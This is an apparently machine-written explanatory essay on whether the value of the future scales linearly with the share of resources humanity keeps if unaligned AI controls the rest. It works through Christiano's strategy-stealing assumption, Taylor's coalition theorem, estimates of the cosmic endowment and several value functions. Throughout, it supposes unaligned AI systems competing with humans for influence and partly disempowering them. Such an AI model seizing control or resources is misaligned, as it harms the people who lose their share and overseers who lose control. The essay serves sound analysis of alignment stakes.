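# Does the value of the future scale linearly with the share of resources humanity keeps?

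## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Discussions of failure usually concern the case where AI systems with their own aims take control and humanity loses everything. But humans could also keep part of the world's resources while unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that do not share human aims, holds the rest. How bad that would be depends on how the value of the future varies with the resources that go into it. If value is proportional to resources, humanity loses about a tenth of the future's potential value for each tenth of the resources it gives up. If value levels off as resources grow, a small share of a very large total could be nearly as good as the whole.

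Suppose that AI multiplies the world economy by a thousand and humans end up with 90%, 50% or 1% of it. Humans would then have 900, 500 or 10 times today's economy. Growth on that scale is speculative, though *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites an estimate that cheap human-level machine intelligence could raise world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years. The paper puts output in 2017 at about $11,000 a head. On that base, an even split among the same population would give each person roughly $9.9 million, $5.5 million or $110,000 a year.

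Someone who mainly wants everybody now alive to be healthy, free and comfortable would see little loss even if humanity kept only 1% of resources. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of it could pay every human $40,000 a year and also supply futuristic healthcare and entertainment. The economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75 for this, and if it grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would cover the same costs more than twice over. But someone who wants the universe to hold as many flourishing lives as it can support would count 99% of those possible lives as lost if humanity kept only 1%.

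These two people agree on every figure but disagree about what the resources are for, so better economic data would not resolve their disagreement. Facts still matter, because the growth may never come or humans may fail to keep what they have. The calculations also assign no value to whatever the AI systems do with their share. If the systems made something good with it, the loss would be smaller, and if they used it to cause suffering, even a 90% share for humanity might not make up for the harm.

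### Where the proportional standard comes from

One standard for judging such splits comes from a 2019 argument by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In his example, humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. One might then hope that, on average across the ways events could turn out, at least 99% of the universe's resources will eventually go to things humans like. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties can expect a hundredth of the total, so the humans together can expect 99%.

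Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's model, players divide a fixed total, and each player's share depends on everyone's actions and on a fact about the world that the players may not know. The game is symmetric, meaning that players who swap actions also swap payoffs. Taylor showed that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact is. With k = 100, for example, a coalition of 99% of the players can secure at least 99% of the total on average. The coalition splits into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and every group picks its actions with the same probabilities as the opponents do. Each group then has the same expected payoff as the opponents,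 so the opponents cannot average more than 1/k of the total. The coalition has to know the opponents' strategy to copy it, but it needs no information about the unknown fact.

The theorem guarantees a majority only a fraction in proportion to its size, as Taylor agreed in a comment. Another commenter pointed out that even this guarantee fails for sizes between the steps, since in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half. Minorities have no guarantee, because Taylor also constructed a symmetric game in which any majority can take almost everything. So if 90%, 50% and 1% were the shares humans *started* with, the argument would cover 90% and 50%. Humans who started with 1% would have no guarantee of keeping it against AI systems acting together.

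Christiano called the premise behind the example the *strategy-stealing assumption*, after a proof technique in game theory which shows that a player cannot be at a disadvantage if she could adopt her opponent's winning strategy. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money and computing hardware are flexible, unlike a half-built monument. Flexibility matters because an unaligned AI may know from the start what it wants to build, whereas humans will probably need a long time to work out what they want and must keep their options open until then.

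Christiano described this as formalising "lowered goalposts" for alignment. A more ambitious goal would be an AI that fully understands human values and brings about the best future according to those values. The lowered goal is only that AI systems help humans compete for influence as well as an unaligned AI competes on its own behalf. This goal suggests the *proportional-share criterion*, under which alignment has succeeded if humanity's share of long-run influence does not fall below its starting share. Christiano treats the strategy-stealing assumption as an approximation, and humanity's share can shrink in several ways when it fails.

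Even where the assumption holds, it concerns only influence. Getting from "humans kept 99% of the influence" to "the future went about 99% as well as it could have" takes a further premise about value. That premise is easy to overlook in Christiano's example because most people would call the result a success whether the missing 1% reduced the future's value by a hundredth or by almost nothing. With larger losses, the proportional-share criterion can fail to track the value of the outcome. By that criterion, alignment has failed if humans start with 99% of the influence and finish with 50%, but succeeded if they start with 50% and stay there. Both histories end with humans holding half, so somebody who cares only about how the future turns out has no reason to grade them differently.

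### Share, amount and value

The question involves three distinct quantities. The *share* is the fraction of all available resources that humans, or AIs acting for them, control. The *amount* is the quantity of resources in that share. The *value* is how good the resulting future is. In the 1% case, humanity's share falls a hundredfold while its amount rises tenfold, and neither number alone is enough to judge whether the future has become better or worse.

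Christiano distinguishes share from amount in a remark in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a post on whether the economics of delegation bears on AI risk. He wrote that AI will probably increase humans' absolute wealth, much as a rising China makes Americans richer if the two countries don't come into conflict. He still saw a problem because people care about their fraction of influence over the future as well as their short-term wealth. That is a claim about values, and someone who is content with the amount can reject it.

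Comparing outcomes that differ in share and amount requires a *value function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its possible results. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, defines these numbers through choices between gambles. It assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve, which is roughly what would happen if things went better than in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. A future is then worth more than one half if having it for certain is better than a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

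This method can be applied to the 50% case by assuming that humans would use whatever resources they keep as well as possible. Someone who is indifferent between keeping half the resources for certain and a coin flip between keeping all of them and going extinct values the half at 0.5. Someone who thinks the coin flip is reckless values the half higher, perhaps at 0.9 or 0.99. The method requires a person's preferences over gambles to be complete and consistent, but on some moral views certain outcomes can't be compared. The person need not be a consequentialist, because someone can rank outcomes without thinking that they must always bring about the best one.

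Value functions differ in how they respond to more resources, and three kinds matter most here.

- On a *linear view*, achievable value rises in proportion to the resources used, as a charity that buys mosquito nets at a fixed price can cover twice as many beds with twice the money.
- Value has *diminishing returns* if each further unit of resources adds less than the one before, as a second blanket on a cold night adds less comfort than the first.
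- On a *bounded view*, value has an upper limit that no amount of resources can exceed, as a patient whom one course of antibiotics has cured gets no healthier from owning the pharmacy.

Diminishing returns do not imply a limit, because each extra unit of resources may add less value than the last while the total still grows past any finite amount. The reverse holds loosely, since a limit means the gains must eventually become tiny. The word "achievable" matters because these views concern the most value that a given stock of resources could yield, and humanity could keep 90% of all resources and waste them.

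### How much there is to divide

An economy a thousand times larger is still small compared with what physics allows. The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Nick Bostrom's argument about "astronomical waste" starts from its size. The endowment is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so nothing leaving Earth today, not even light, could ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that the region within it contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

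Other published figures differ considerably. Bostrom and colleagues give 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, and Forethought uses 10²². *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Some writers give 4 billion galaxies rather than Ord's 20 billion.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how many galaxies self-copying probes could reach from a single launch: 116 million at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.13 billion at 99%. The last figure is the source of the "4 billion". Reachable volume grows with the cube of distance, so by Ord's estimate, a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light would bring only a thousandth as much matter within reach.

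The gap between 4 billion and 20 billion galaxies comes from differences in method rather than launch speed, since 99% of light speed is nearly light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg let their probes coast, and the expansion of space slows a coasting probe, so even the fastest get only about 13 billion light years away, which nearly halves the reachable volume. They also count only "bright" galaxies and estimate that the observable universe contains 170 billion of them, while Ord counts 400 billion galaxies of all kinds.

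The number of stars in a typical galaxy is also poorly known. Armstrong and Sandberg give the Milky Way 250 billion. Bostrom and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sandberg's work for their range of star counts, but dividing those counts by Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts gives only about 10 to 25 billion stars per galaxy. Forethought's figures imply 500 billion. Ord warns that astronomers may find many more small, faint galaxies, which would raise the number of galaxies and lower the average number of stars in each.

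The calculations that follow use 20 billion galaxies, which is Ord's physical limit, and 10²² stars, the middle of his range. These figures match Forethought's and don't depend on guesses about future engines. They are best treated as upper bounds, because about 98% of the matter in the region is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies. Other civilisations might also claim some of the rest, though Bostrom and colleagues assume there are no other civilisations. Delay matters little by comparison, since the region loses only about three of its 20 billion galaxies a year.

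A deeper uncertainty is whether dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Ord's limits assume that it does, as does ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology. That assumption looks less secure than it did in 2021. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) describes results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a large survey of cosmic distances. Combined with other observations, they gave evidence at more than three standard deviations that dark energy is changing. Unevenly spread matter may be another explanation for this evidence. *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy* (Macpherson and Valogiannis, 2026) reports simulations of universes with uneven matter and dark energy that is constant on average. One of the 20 simulated observers inferred values consistent with the survey's. Observers could therefore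 mistake constant dark energy for changing dark energy, though this looks rare based on such a small sample.

A modest change in dark energy would not change Ord's picture much, because the number of reachable galaxies stays finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped for good, that limit would disappear. If dark energy grew stronger without end, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time.

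On a linear view, the size of the endowment does not affect the fraction of value humanity loses when it loses a given share. Losing a tenth of the stars means losing a tenth of the value, whether there are 10¹⁸ stars or 10²². On a bounded view, the size can matter a great deal, because the value humanity keeps depends on how much it can do with a small share. One per cent of 10²² stars is 10²⁰, the top of Bostrom and colleagues' range for the entire endowment. One per cent of their lowest figure, 10¹⁸, is still 10¹⁶ stars, about 40,000 times as many as Armstrong and Sandberg give for the Milky Way.

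## Calculating what a lost share costs

Once somebody has chosen a value function, a few lines of arithmetic give the cost of a lost share. Set today's resources at 1. If the economy grows G-fold and humans keep a share s of it, they end up with c = sG times what they have now. The calculation needs the value of what humans have today, u(1), the value of having everything, u(G), and the value of what they actually keep, u(sG). The whole gain that growth makes possible is u(G) − u(1), and humans miss u(G) − u(sG) of it. So

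fraction of the gain lost = [u(G) − u(sG)] / [u(G) − u(1)]

Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, does not change this fraction, so using it doesn't require deciding which outcome counts as zero.

The answer depends heavily on the function. These three behave very differently:

- Linear: u = c.
- Logarithmic: u = ln c, the natural logarithm. Multiplying resources by a given factor always adds the same amount of value, wherever one starts. Each doubling adds 0.69 and each tenfold increase adds 2.30.
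- Bounded: u = 1 − 1/c. Value is 0 at today's level, 0.9 at ten times that level and 0.99 at a hundred times, and it never reaches 1.

All three belong to one family, which Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use to weigh faster growth against the risk of human extinction:

u = (c^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The number θ (theta) sets how quickly returns diminish. At θ = 0 the formula gives c − 1, which is linear. The formula approaches ln c as θ approaches 1, and it gives 1 − 1/c at θ = 2.

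### From a thousandfold economy to the stars

If G = 1,000 and humans lose a tenth of the total, they keep 900 times today's resources. On the linear function, they lose 100 of a possible gain of 999, or about 10%. On the logarithmic function, they lose 0.105 of a possible gain of 6.91 (ln 1,000), or 1.5%. The bounded function gives 0.9990 for keeping everything and 0.9989 for keeping nine tenths, so they lose about 0.01% of the possible gain.

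If the economy grows a thousandfold and humans keep only 1%, they have ten times today's resources. The bounded function gives this a value of 0.9, about 90% of its maximum. But if they keep 0.1%, they have the same resources as today, and the gain is zero under all three functions. So even on a bounded view, some small shares are inadequate. Under the bounded function, dropping from 100% to 1% loses about a tenth of the possible gain, and dropping from 1% to 0.1% loses the other nine tenths.

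The table repeats the calculation for two much larger economies. The Sun gives off roughly 10¹³ times as much energy as humanity now uses, so ten-billionfold (10¹⁰) growth would be possible within our solar system if output rose in proportion to energy use. Growth by a factor of 10²² would mean an economy the size of today's for every star humanity could reach. Each cell shows the percentage of the gain over today that humans lose.

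| Growth (G) | Share kept (s) | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 90% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 10³ | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10³ | 1% | 99% | 67% | 9.9% |
| 10³ | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10¹⁰ | 90% | 10% | 0.46% | 10⁻⁹% |
| 10¹⁰ | 50% | 50% | 3.0% | 10⁻⁸% |
| 10¹⁰ | 1% | 99% | 20% | 10⁻⁶% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 99.9% | 30% | 10⁻⁵% |
| 10²² | 90% | 10% | 0.21% | 10⁻²¹% |
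| 10²² | 50% | 50% | 1.4% | 10⁻²⁰% |
| 10²² | 1% | 99% | 9.1% | 10⁻¹⁸% |
| 10²² | 0.1% | 99.9% | 14% | 10⁻¹⁷% |

The losses in the linear column hardly change as the economy grows. In the bounded column, the loss is (1/s − 1)/(G − 1), so if the economy is ten times larger, losing the same share causes a loss about ten times smaller.

If value is the logarithm of resources, losing a tenth of them lowers value by ln G − ln 0.9G. The growth factor G cancels out, leaving −ln 0.9, or 0.105, so the loss is the same whether the world is a thousand times richer than today or 10²² times richer. A civilisation spread across billions of galaxies that loses a tenth of its resources loses as much value as today's world would if its economy shrank by a tenth. The percentages in the table fall only because the total gain grows, and it grows slowly. Halving the percentage requires squaring the growth factor,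 so a lost tenth is still 0.76% of the gain after millionfold growth.

Because the logarithm grows so slowly, disagreement about the number of stars barely matters on a logarithmic view. *If the stars were given out today*, an online essay that divides the stars among people in proportion to their wealth, assumes 100 billion stars in each of 20 billion galaxies. That makes 2 × 10²¹ stars, a fifth of the number used here. With that count, losing a tenth of the stars reduces the value of the future by 0.215% instead of 0.208%. Any count from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ gives a loss between 0.20% and 0.25%.

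### Drexler's Paretotopian argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer who pioneered the idea of nanotechnology, used the logarithm to argue that great abundance could remove much of the motive for fighting over resources. He made the argument in a conference talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and in an article of the same title (2024). "Paretotopian" is his word for futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. It builds on the economic term "Pareto-preferred", which describes an outcome that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

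He starts with two parties dividing a fixed total. Suppose each has half, and the total then grows by 50%. An even split takes each party from 0.5 to 0.75. If one party grabs 90% instead, it ends up with 1.35 and the other drops to 0.15, less than a third of what it had. The temptation to grab is strong even with diminishing returns, because on a logarithmic scale the party gains 0.99 by grabbing and 0.41 by splitting evenly.

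If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split makes each party a thousand times richer, a logarithmic gain of 6.9. Taking 90% raises that gain to 7.5, only 9% more, and the party left with 10% is still 200 times richer than it was. Drexler adds that trying to take nearly everything invites conflict, and he concludes that, given this risk, the expected benefit of greed is negative. The arithmetic supports him if conflict is at all dangerous. If a failed attempt would leave the party no richer than it began, the attempt needs a better than 92% chance of success to beat the even split. If the total grew by only 50%, the threshold would be 41%.

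Taking 90% rather than half adds the same 0.59 of value in both cases, since the logarithm depends only on the ratio between the two shares. The cases differ in how much a party already gets by being reasonable. For this reason, Drexler stresses that the parties must face what is in effect a single decision covering the whole expansion. A thousandfold expansion could also arrive as seventeen successive rises of 50%, and parties who looked only one step ahead would then face the tempting version of the choice seventeen times.

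The argument also holds only if every party has diminishing returns to resources. An AI system with linear aims would still value 90% of the total 1.8 times as much as half of it, however large the total became. So Drexler's case is a stronger reason for human groups to share with one another than for anyone to expect restraint from an unaligned AI. It is relevant to how humans should feel about holding half, but only if what they value grows with the logarithm of resources.

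Drexler himself doubts that the logarithm reflects how people value very large sums. In a note to the article, he compares going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 with receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. The logarithm treats the two gains as equal because both are doublings, but Drexler thinks that most people now living on $100,000 would be far more motivated to double their income than to double an enormous windfall. If he is right, people care even less about the size of their share of a vast total than the logarithm implies, and the table's logarithmic column overstates their loss.

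One could respond by switching to the bounded function, on which the first doubling adds 0.5 and the second 0.0005. Drexler instead concludes that the value people place on an outcome depends on their situation when they judge it. Somebody who has lived on $100 million for years might care a good deal about a second hundred million. A fixed bounded function rules that out, so anyone using one has to say whether it describes the preferences of people today or those of the people who will live with the result. His example also concerns personal spending, so it is no reason to think that a person's *moral* interest in the number of good lives declines at the same rate.

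### The cornucopia argument

Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without choosing a function. In the section "Cornucopia", they argue that after enough growth, a small fraction of output could come close to satisfying many values that have diminishing returns. Their main example is the $40,000 basic income, paid for with 5% of the world economy.

Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost about $304 trillion a year. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion (6 × 10¹⁵). Output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after allowing for lower prices in poorer countries, so it would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or double about six times. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take 210 years. But Bostrom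 and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that once machines match human intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month.

More recent figures make the target look slightly nearer. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which draws on projections from the International Monetary Fund, gives world output of $123.6 trillion for 2026. To pay about 8.3 billion people, the economy would have to grow about 54-fold at market exchange rates. Inflation accounts for some of that improvement, because $40,000 buys less now than it did in 2017.

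Bostrom and colleagues then consider a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everybody in the world an excellent life. Whether a poor state gives 0.1% or nothing makes little difference, since neither would achieve much. For the extremely rich state, they suggest, the choice between 0.1%, 1% and 10% might matter less than giving more than 0%. They coin the term "epsilon-magnanimity" for this minimal generosity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Similarly, a planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for cheap meat and only slightly about animals would act against factory farming at some level of wealth, but a planner who did not care about animals at all never would.

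How rich a state has to be before 0.1% is enough depends on what counts as an excellent life. If it means $40,000 a year for everyone, the economy has to grow about 3,750-fold from its 2017 level, measured at market exchange rates. If the economy were a thousand times larger than in 2017, 0.1% would give each person about $11,000, the average output per person in 2017.

Two of the three functions, ln c and 1 − 1/c, need adjusting before they can test the claim about 0%, because both fall to minus infinity as c approaches zero. Growiec and Prettner avoid this by measuring consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to stay alive, and both life at that minimum and death have a value of zero. Suppose that people today consume ten times the minimum, which would put the minimum at about $3 a day, and that the economy grows 10,000-fold.

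On the bounded function, going from nothing to 0.1% adds 0.99, and going from 0.1% to 10% adds only 0.0099. The first step adds a hundred times as much as the second, which supports Bostrom and colleagues' point. On the logarithmic function, the two steps add the same amount, 4.6 each. On the linear function, the second step adds a hundred times as much as the first. So the argument needs satiable values, and diminishing returns alone do not support it. Bostrom and colleagues do limit it to values that a modest amount of resources can satisfy and that nobody opposes except because of the resources they would use.

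### Common errors

People often measure from today in one place and from the best possible future in another. Someone might say that humans with 1% of a thousandfold economy have lost 99% of what they could have had, and then that they have secured 90% of the benefits. The first figure is correct on a linear function and the second on a bounded one, but they can't be used together. The shares of the possible gain that humans get and miss must add up to 100%, and these add up to 189%. With the same function for both shares, humans get about 1% of the gain and miss 99% on the linear function, get 33% and miss 67% on the logarithmic one, and get 90% and miss 10% on the bounded one.

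A subtler version of the same error is to quote a percentage loss without saying where the scale starts. The table gives losses as a share of the gain over today, whereas the scale in *No Easy Eutopia* starts from extinction. With the bounded function and today at ten times subsistence, present life already has a value of 0.9. If resources grow a thousandfold, keeping everything raises that to 0.9999, and keeping 1% raises it to 0.99. The difference of 0.0099 is about 10% of the gain over today but only 1% of the gap between extinction and the best outcome. Both percentages are right, but the same loss can look ten times larger or smaller depending on which one is quoted.

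Treating "diminishing" as "bounded" leads to bigger mistakes. In Growiec and Prettner's family, value has no ceiling when θ is 1 or less, and a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1) when θ is above 1. At θ = 0.7, the lowest figure they consider, returns diminish, but losing a tenth of resources removes 3.6% of the gain when the economy grows a thousandfold and 3.1% when it grows by a factor of 10²². Further growth doesn't bring the loss below 3.1%. A tiny share of a huge total isn't close to enough at this θ, because someone who keeps 1% loses 86% of the gain in the smaller economy and 75% in the larger one.

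Repeatedly doubling the resources helps catch this error. On the logarithmic function, the value of one more unit halves with every doubling, but each doubling adds twice as many units as the last. Every doubling therefore contributes the same amount, and the total eventually passes any limit. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that on bounded functions, the value of one more unit must eventually fall by more than half with each doubling. On 1 − 1/c, it falls by three quarters. Anyone who claims that value levels off should therefore be able to explain why the thousandth doubling would add less than the tenth.

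Even if value has a ceiling, a small share may not be enough, because value may approach the ceiling slowly. Value has a ceiling at θ = 1.5, but keeping only 1% of an economy that has grown a thousandfold loses 29% of the gain in value from that growth, about three times the loss at θ = 2.

Population may grow along with resources. The $40,000 income is calculated for the 2018 population. If the population grew 50-fold while the fund stayed the same, each person would receive $800. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this could happen quickly with digital minds, which can copy themselves, and that without some limit on copying, average income could fall close to subsistence. One remedy they mention is to require anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough money to support it. Dividing a future economy by today's population therefore overstates income per person if the population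 grows. If humans keep 1% of a thousandfold economy and become ten times as numerous, each person has only what people have today, and a bounded function of each person's resources shows no gain. Whether the future has improved then depends on whether the additional lives are valuable in themselves. If they are, total value can rise in proportion to resources even though each person's returns diminish.

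## The case that value is proportional to resources

Imagine two galaxies that each hold a trillion people with good lives, so far apart that nobody in one can affect or learn of anybody in the other. Together they seem to contain twice as much value as either galaxy alone, since the existence of one doesn't make the people in the other less happy or their deaths a smaller loss. An *aggregative view* implies this because it takes the value of an outcome to be the sum of the value of the lives or experiences in it.

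The example assumes *separability*, meaning that each region of space and time contributes to total value independently of what happens elsewhere. On the largest scales the universe looks much the same everywhere, so equal volumes can support equally good civilisations. Given separability, twice the volume can then hold twice the value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, which appears in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill add the converse, that only linear views are separable at large enough scales.

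If returns to resources diminish, the value of saving a distant planet depends on how many other planets are doing well. Rescuers would need to know about those planets to know how much the rescue mattered, even if none of them could ever affect the one in danger. That seems wrong when people's lives are at stake, but less wrong for some other goods. If mathematicians in a thousand galaxies independently prove the same theorem, the thousandth proof arguably adds little. Someone who cares mainly about discovery or variety therefore has a reason to reject separability, the assumption that the value of what happens in one place doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere.

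Most familiar cases of diminishing returns are not evidence against value being proportional to resources. A town's tenth hospital saves fewer lives than its first, but only because the other nine already treat most of the patients. Each life it saves is worth as much as any other. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that practical effects of this kind even out once a civilisation is large enough, though they note that specialisation and trade could make returns increase with scale.

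### Astronomical waste

The classic use of this reasoning is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many good lives humanity forgoes while the stars' energy goes unused. Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to contain 10¹³ stars, a billionth of the 10²² in the cosmic endowment. He cites an estimate that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom puts this at about 10²⁹ lives a second, although the division gives closer to 3 × 10²⁸.

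Anyone who doubts that simulated minds would have experiences can use Bostrom's lower figure, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay then means more than 10¹³ fewer lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive now. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but his argument depends only on the number being huge.

Bostrom concluded from numbers like these that safety matters far more than the speed of technological progress, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody could plausibly change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing everything. Bostrom accordingly judges that cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more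 than ten million years. The expansion of space also removes resources slowly. If about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies slip out of reach each year, losing 1% of them takes some 67 million years.

On a linear view, losing a tenth of all resources is as bad as a delay of 100 million years or ten extra percentage points of extinction risk. Bostrom advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk, by which he meant the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or has its potential permanently and drastically curtailed. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* asks why only drastic losses should count. If AI disempowered humanity but conserved it as people conserve giant pandas, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. A future in which humans keep 90% of resources probably would not be, but on a linear view losing the other 10% is still a tenth as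 bad as losing everything.

Bostrom's conclusion holds for utilitarianism and for views that also value friendship, character or beauty, as long as they don't count one person's welfare for less because many other people exist, and don't discount the future. He adds that a view can be partly non-aggregative and still support a similar conclusion. For example, someone might think that half the value of the best possible future comes from variety, which one galaxy could supply in full, and half from the number of good lives. On that view, losing a tenth of the resources would reduce the value by 5%, and keeping only the Milky Way would reduce it by almost exactly half.

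### Satiable people, unlimited total

Total value can keep growing with resources if the population grows too, even if each person can have enough. Bostrom acknowledges that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money.

Let R be the total resources, N the number of people and u(x) the value of a life that uses x units of resources. With equal shares, each person gets x = R/N and the total value is

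N · u(R/N) = R · u(x)/x

If each person gets x resources and this produces value u(x), the value per unit of resources is u(x)/x, which doesn't depend on the total resources R. If planners can choose the population, they should pick the x that maximizes u(x)/x, whatever the size of R. If the maximum is k, the best achievable total value is k × R, which is proportional to resources.

The bounded function u(x) = 1 − 1/x illustrates this. Here x is each person's resources, measured in multiples of the amount that makes a life barely worth living, so u(1) = 0. The value per unit of resources is 1/x − 1/x², which is highest at x = 2, where its slope, −1/x² + 2/x³, is zero. Each person should therefore get two units, which gives each life half the maximum value. With total resources R, the population should be R/2 and the total value is R/4, which is proportional to R. The table compares this with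 a population that stays at 100.

| Total resources (R) | Total value with 100 people | Best total value with any number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 250,000 |

A thousandfold increase in resources adds 11% to the value of the fixed population and multiplies the value of the free one by a thousand. Logarithmic returns give the same pattern. With u(x) = ln x, the free population's total value is highest at about 2.72 units per person, where it is about 0.37R.

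Two units each is not much when one unit makes a life barely worth living, and many people would prefer a smaller, richer population. *Critical-level views* can accommodate this preference and still be linear. On these views, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 on the bounded function, the ideal amount is four units per person and the best total is R/16. If it is 0.9, the ideal amount rises to 20 units and the best total falls to R/400. A higher threshold therefore favors fewer and better lives, but doubling the resources still doubles the best total.

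To avoid proportionality, one has to deny that adding good lives makes the world better in this way. Someone who cares about average welfare can deny this, because the average is u(x), which levels off whenever u does. Someone with a *person-affecting view* can deny it too. On that view, people have obligations to those who exist or will exist anyway but no reason to create more happy people, so the population is effectively fixed, as in the table's middle column.

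Even a fixed population might keep benefiting from more resources. Bostrom suggests that future technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he sees no reason why their benefits must fall off sharply. If a person's billionth year of life is as good as the fortieth, that person's welfare doesn't have the ceiling implied by 1 − 1/x. Today's billionaires are poor evidence of how much people could gain from extra resources, because none of them can buy a second century of healthy life.

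### The price of a lost share

Losing a tenth of the cosmic endowment would mean losing two billion galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, that is as bad as a 10% chance of losing everything, provided humans would use each unit equally well whether they kept 90% of the endowment or all of it.

Small shares look much worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on a linear view, an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future if the other 20 billion galaxies held nothing good. A one-in-a-billion chance of the best future would then be better than the certainty of that society. Many people consider this implication reason enough to reject linear views. Anyone who accepts a linear view must hold that, compared with the best feasible future, a thriving galaxy is barely better than extinction.

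So a large share is necessary for a future close to the best, but it is not sufficient. The value humanity achieves is its share of resources multiplied by its efficiency, which is the value people get from each unit of resources as a fraction of what the best possible use would yield. If humans keep 90% of resources and use them at 1% efficiency, they achieve 0.9% of the possible value. If they keep 10% and use it at 50% efficiency, they achieve 5%. With the 90% share, they would need an efficiency of about 5.6% to achieve as much.

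Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an efficiency of 1% is not absurdly low, even for a rich and happy civilisation, because value per unit of resources is probably *fat-tailed*: a few uses are so much better than typical ones that everything else is far below the best. Part of their argument relies on separability, the assumption that every parcel of resources counts independently. If so, some arrangement of matter should yield more value per unit than any other, and the best future consists of as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be as big as a planet with a long history or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilisation could build so many different things that it is unlikely to come close to the best one by accident.

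They support this with familiar examples of fat tails, such as wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. The evidence is weaker for experiences themselves. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both were exaggerating. In a preliminary survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests a skewed distribution, but the survey relies on memory and measures intensity rather than value, and a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a hundred.

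Perhaps a better argument is that value may depend on several factors at once. If happiness, freedom, variety and so on multiply together, a serious failure in one makes the product small. In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill score the future on five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and multiply the scores. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only 0.03, compared with 0.48 for a result at the 99.9th percentile. The average future therefore has about 7% of the value of an excellent one. The model assumes that the factors multiply and that nobody is trying to improve them, and either assumption could be wrong. For example, people who noticed that their society scored 0.1 for freedom might well try to raise it.

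If efficiency varies this much, then on a linear view, whether humans keep 90% or 99% of resources matters less than how they use them. Keeping resources still has one advantage over using them well immediately, because people can learn to use resources better later but may never recover the ones they lose.

### What others do with the lost share

Resources that humans lose do not vanish. Let q be the value that the new owners get from each unit, divided by the value humans would have got from it. Then

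net loss = lost share × (1 − q)

where the loss is a fraction of what humans would have achieved with everything. If humans lose a tenth and q is 0, the loss is the full 10%. It falls to 5% at q = 0.5 and to nothing at q = 1. If the new owners cause as much harm per unit as humans would have done good, q is −1 and losing a tenth costs 20%.

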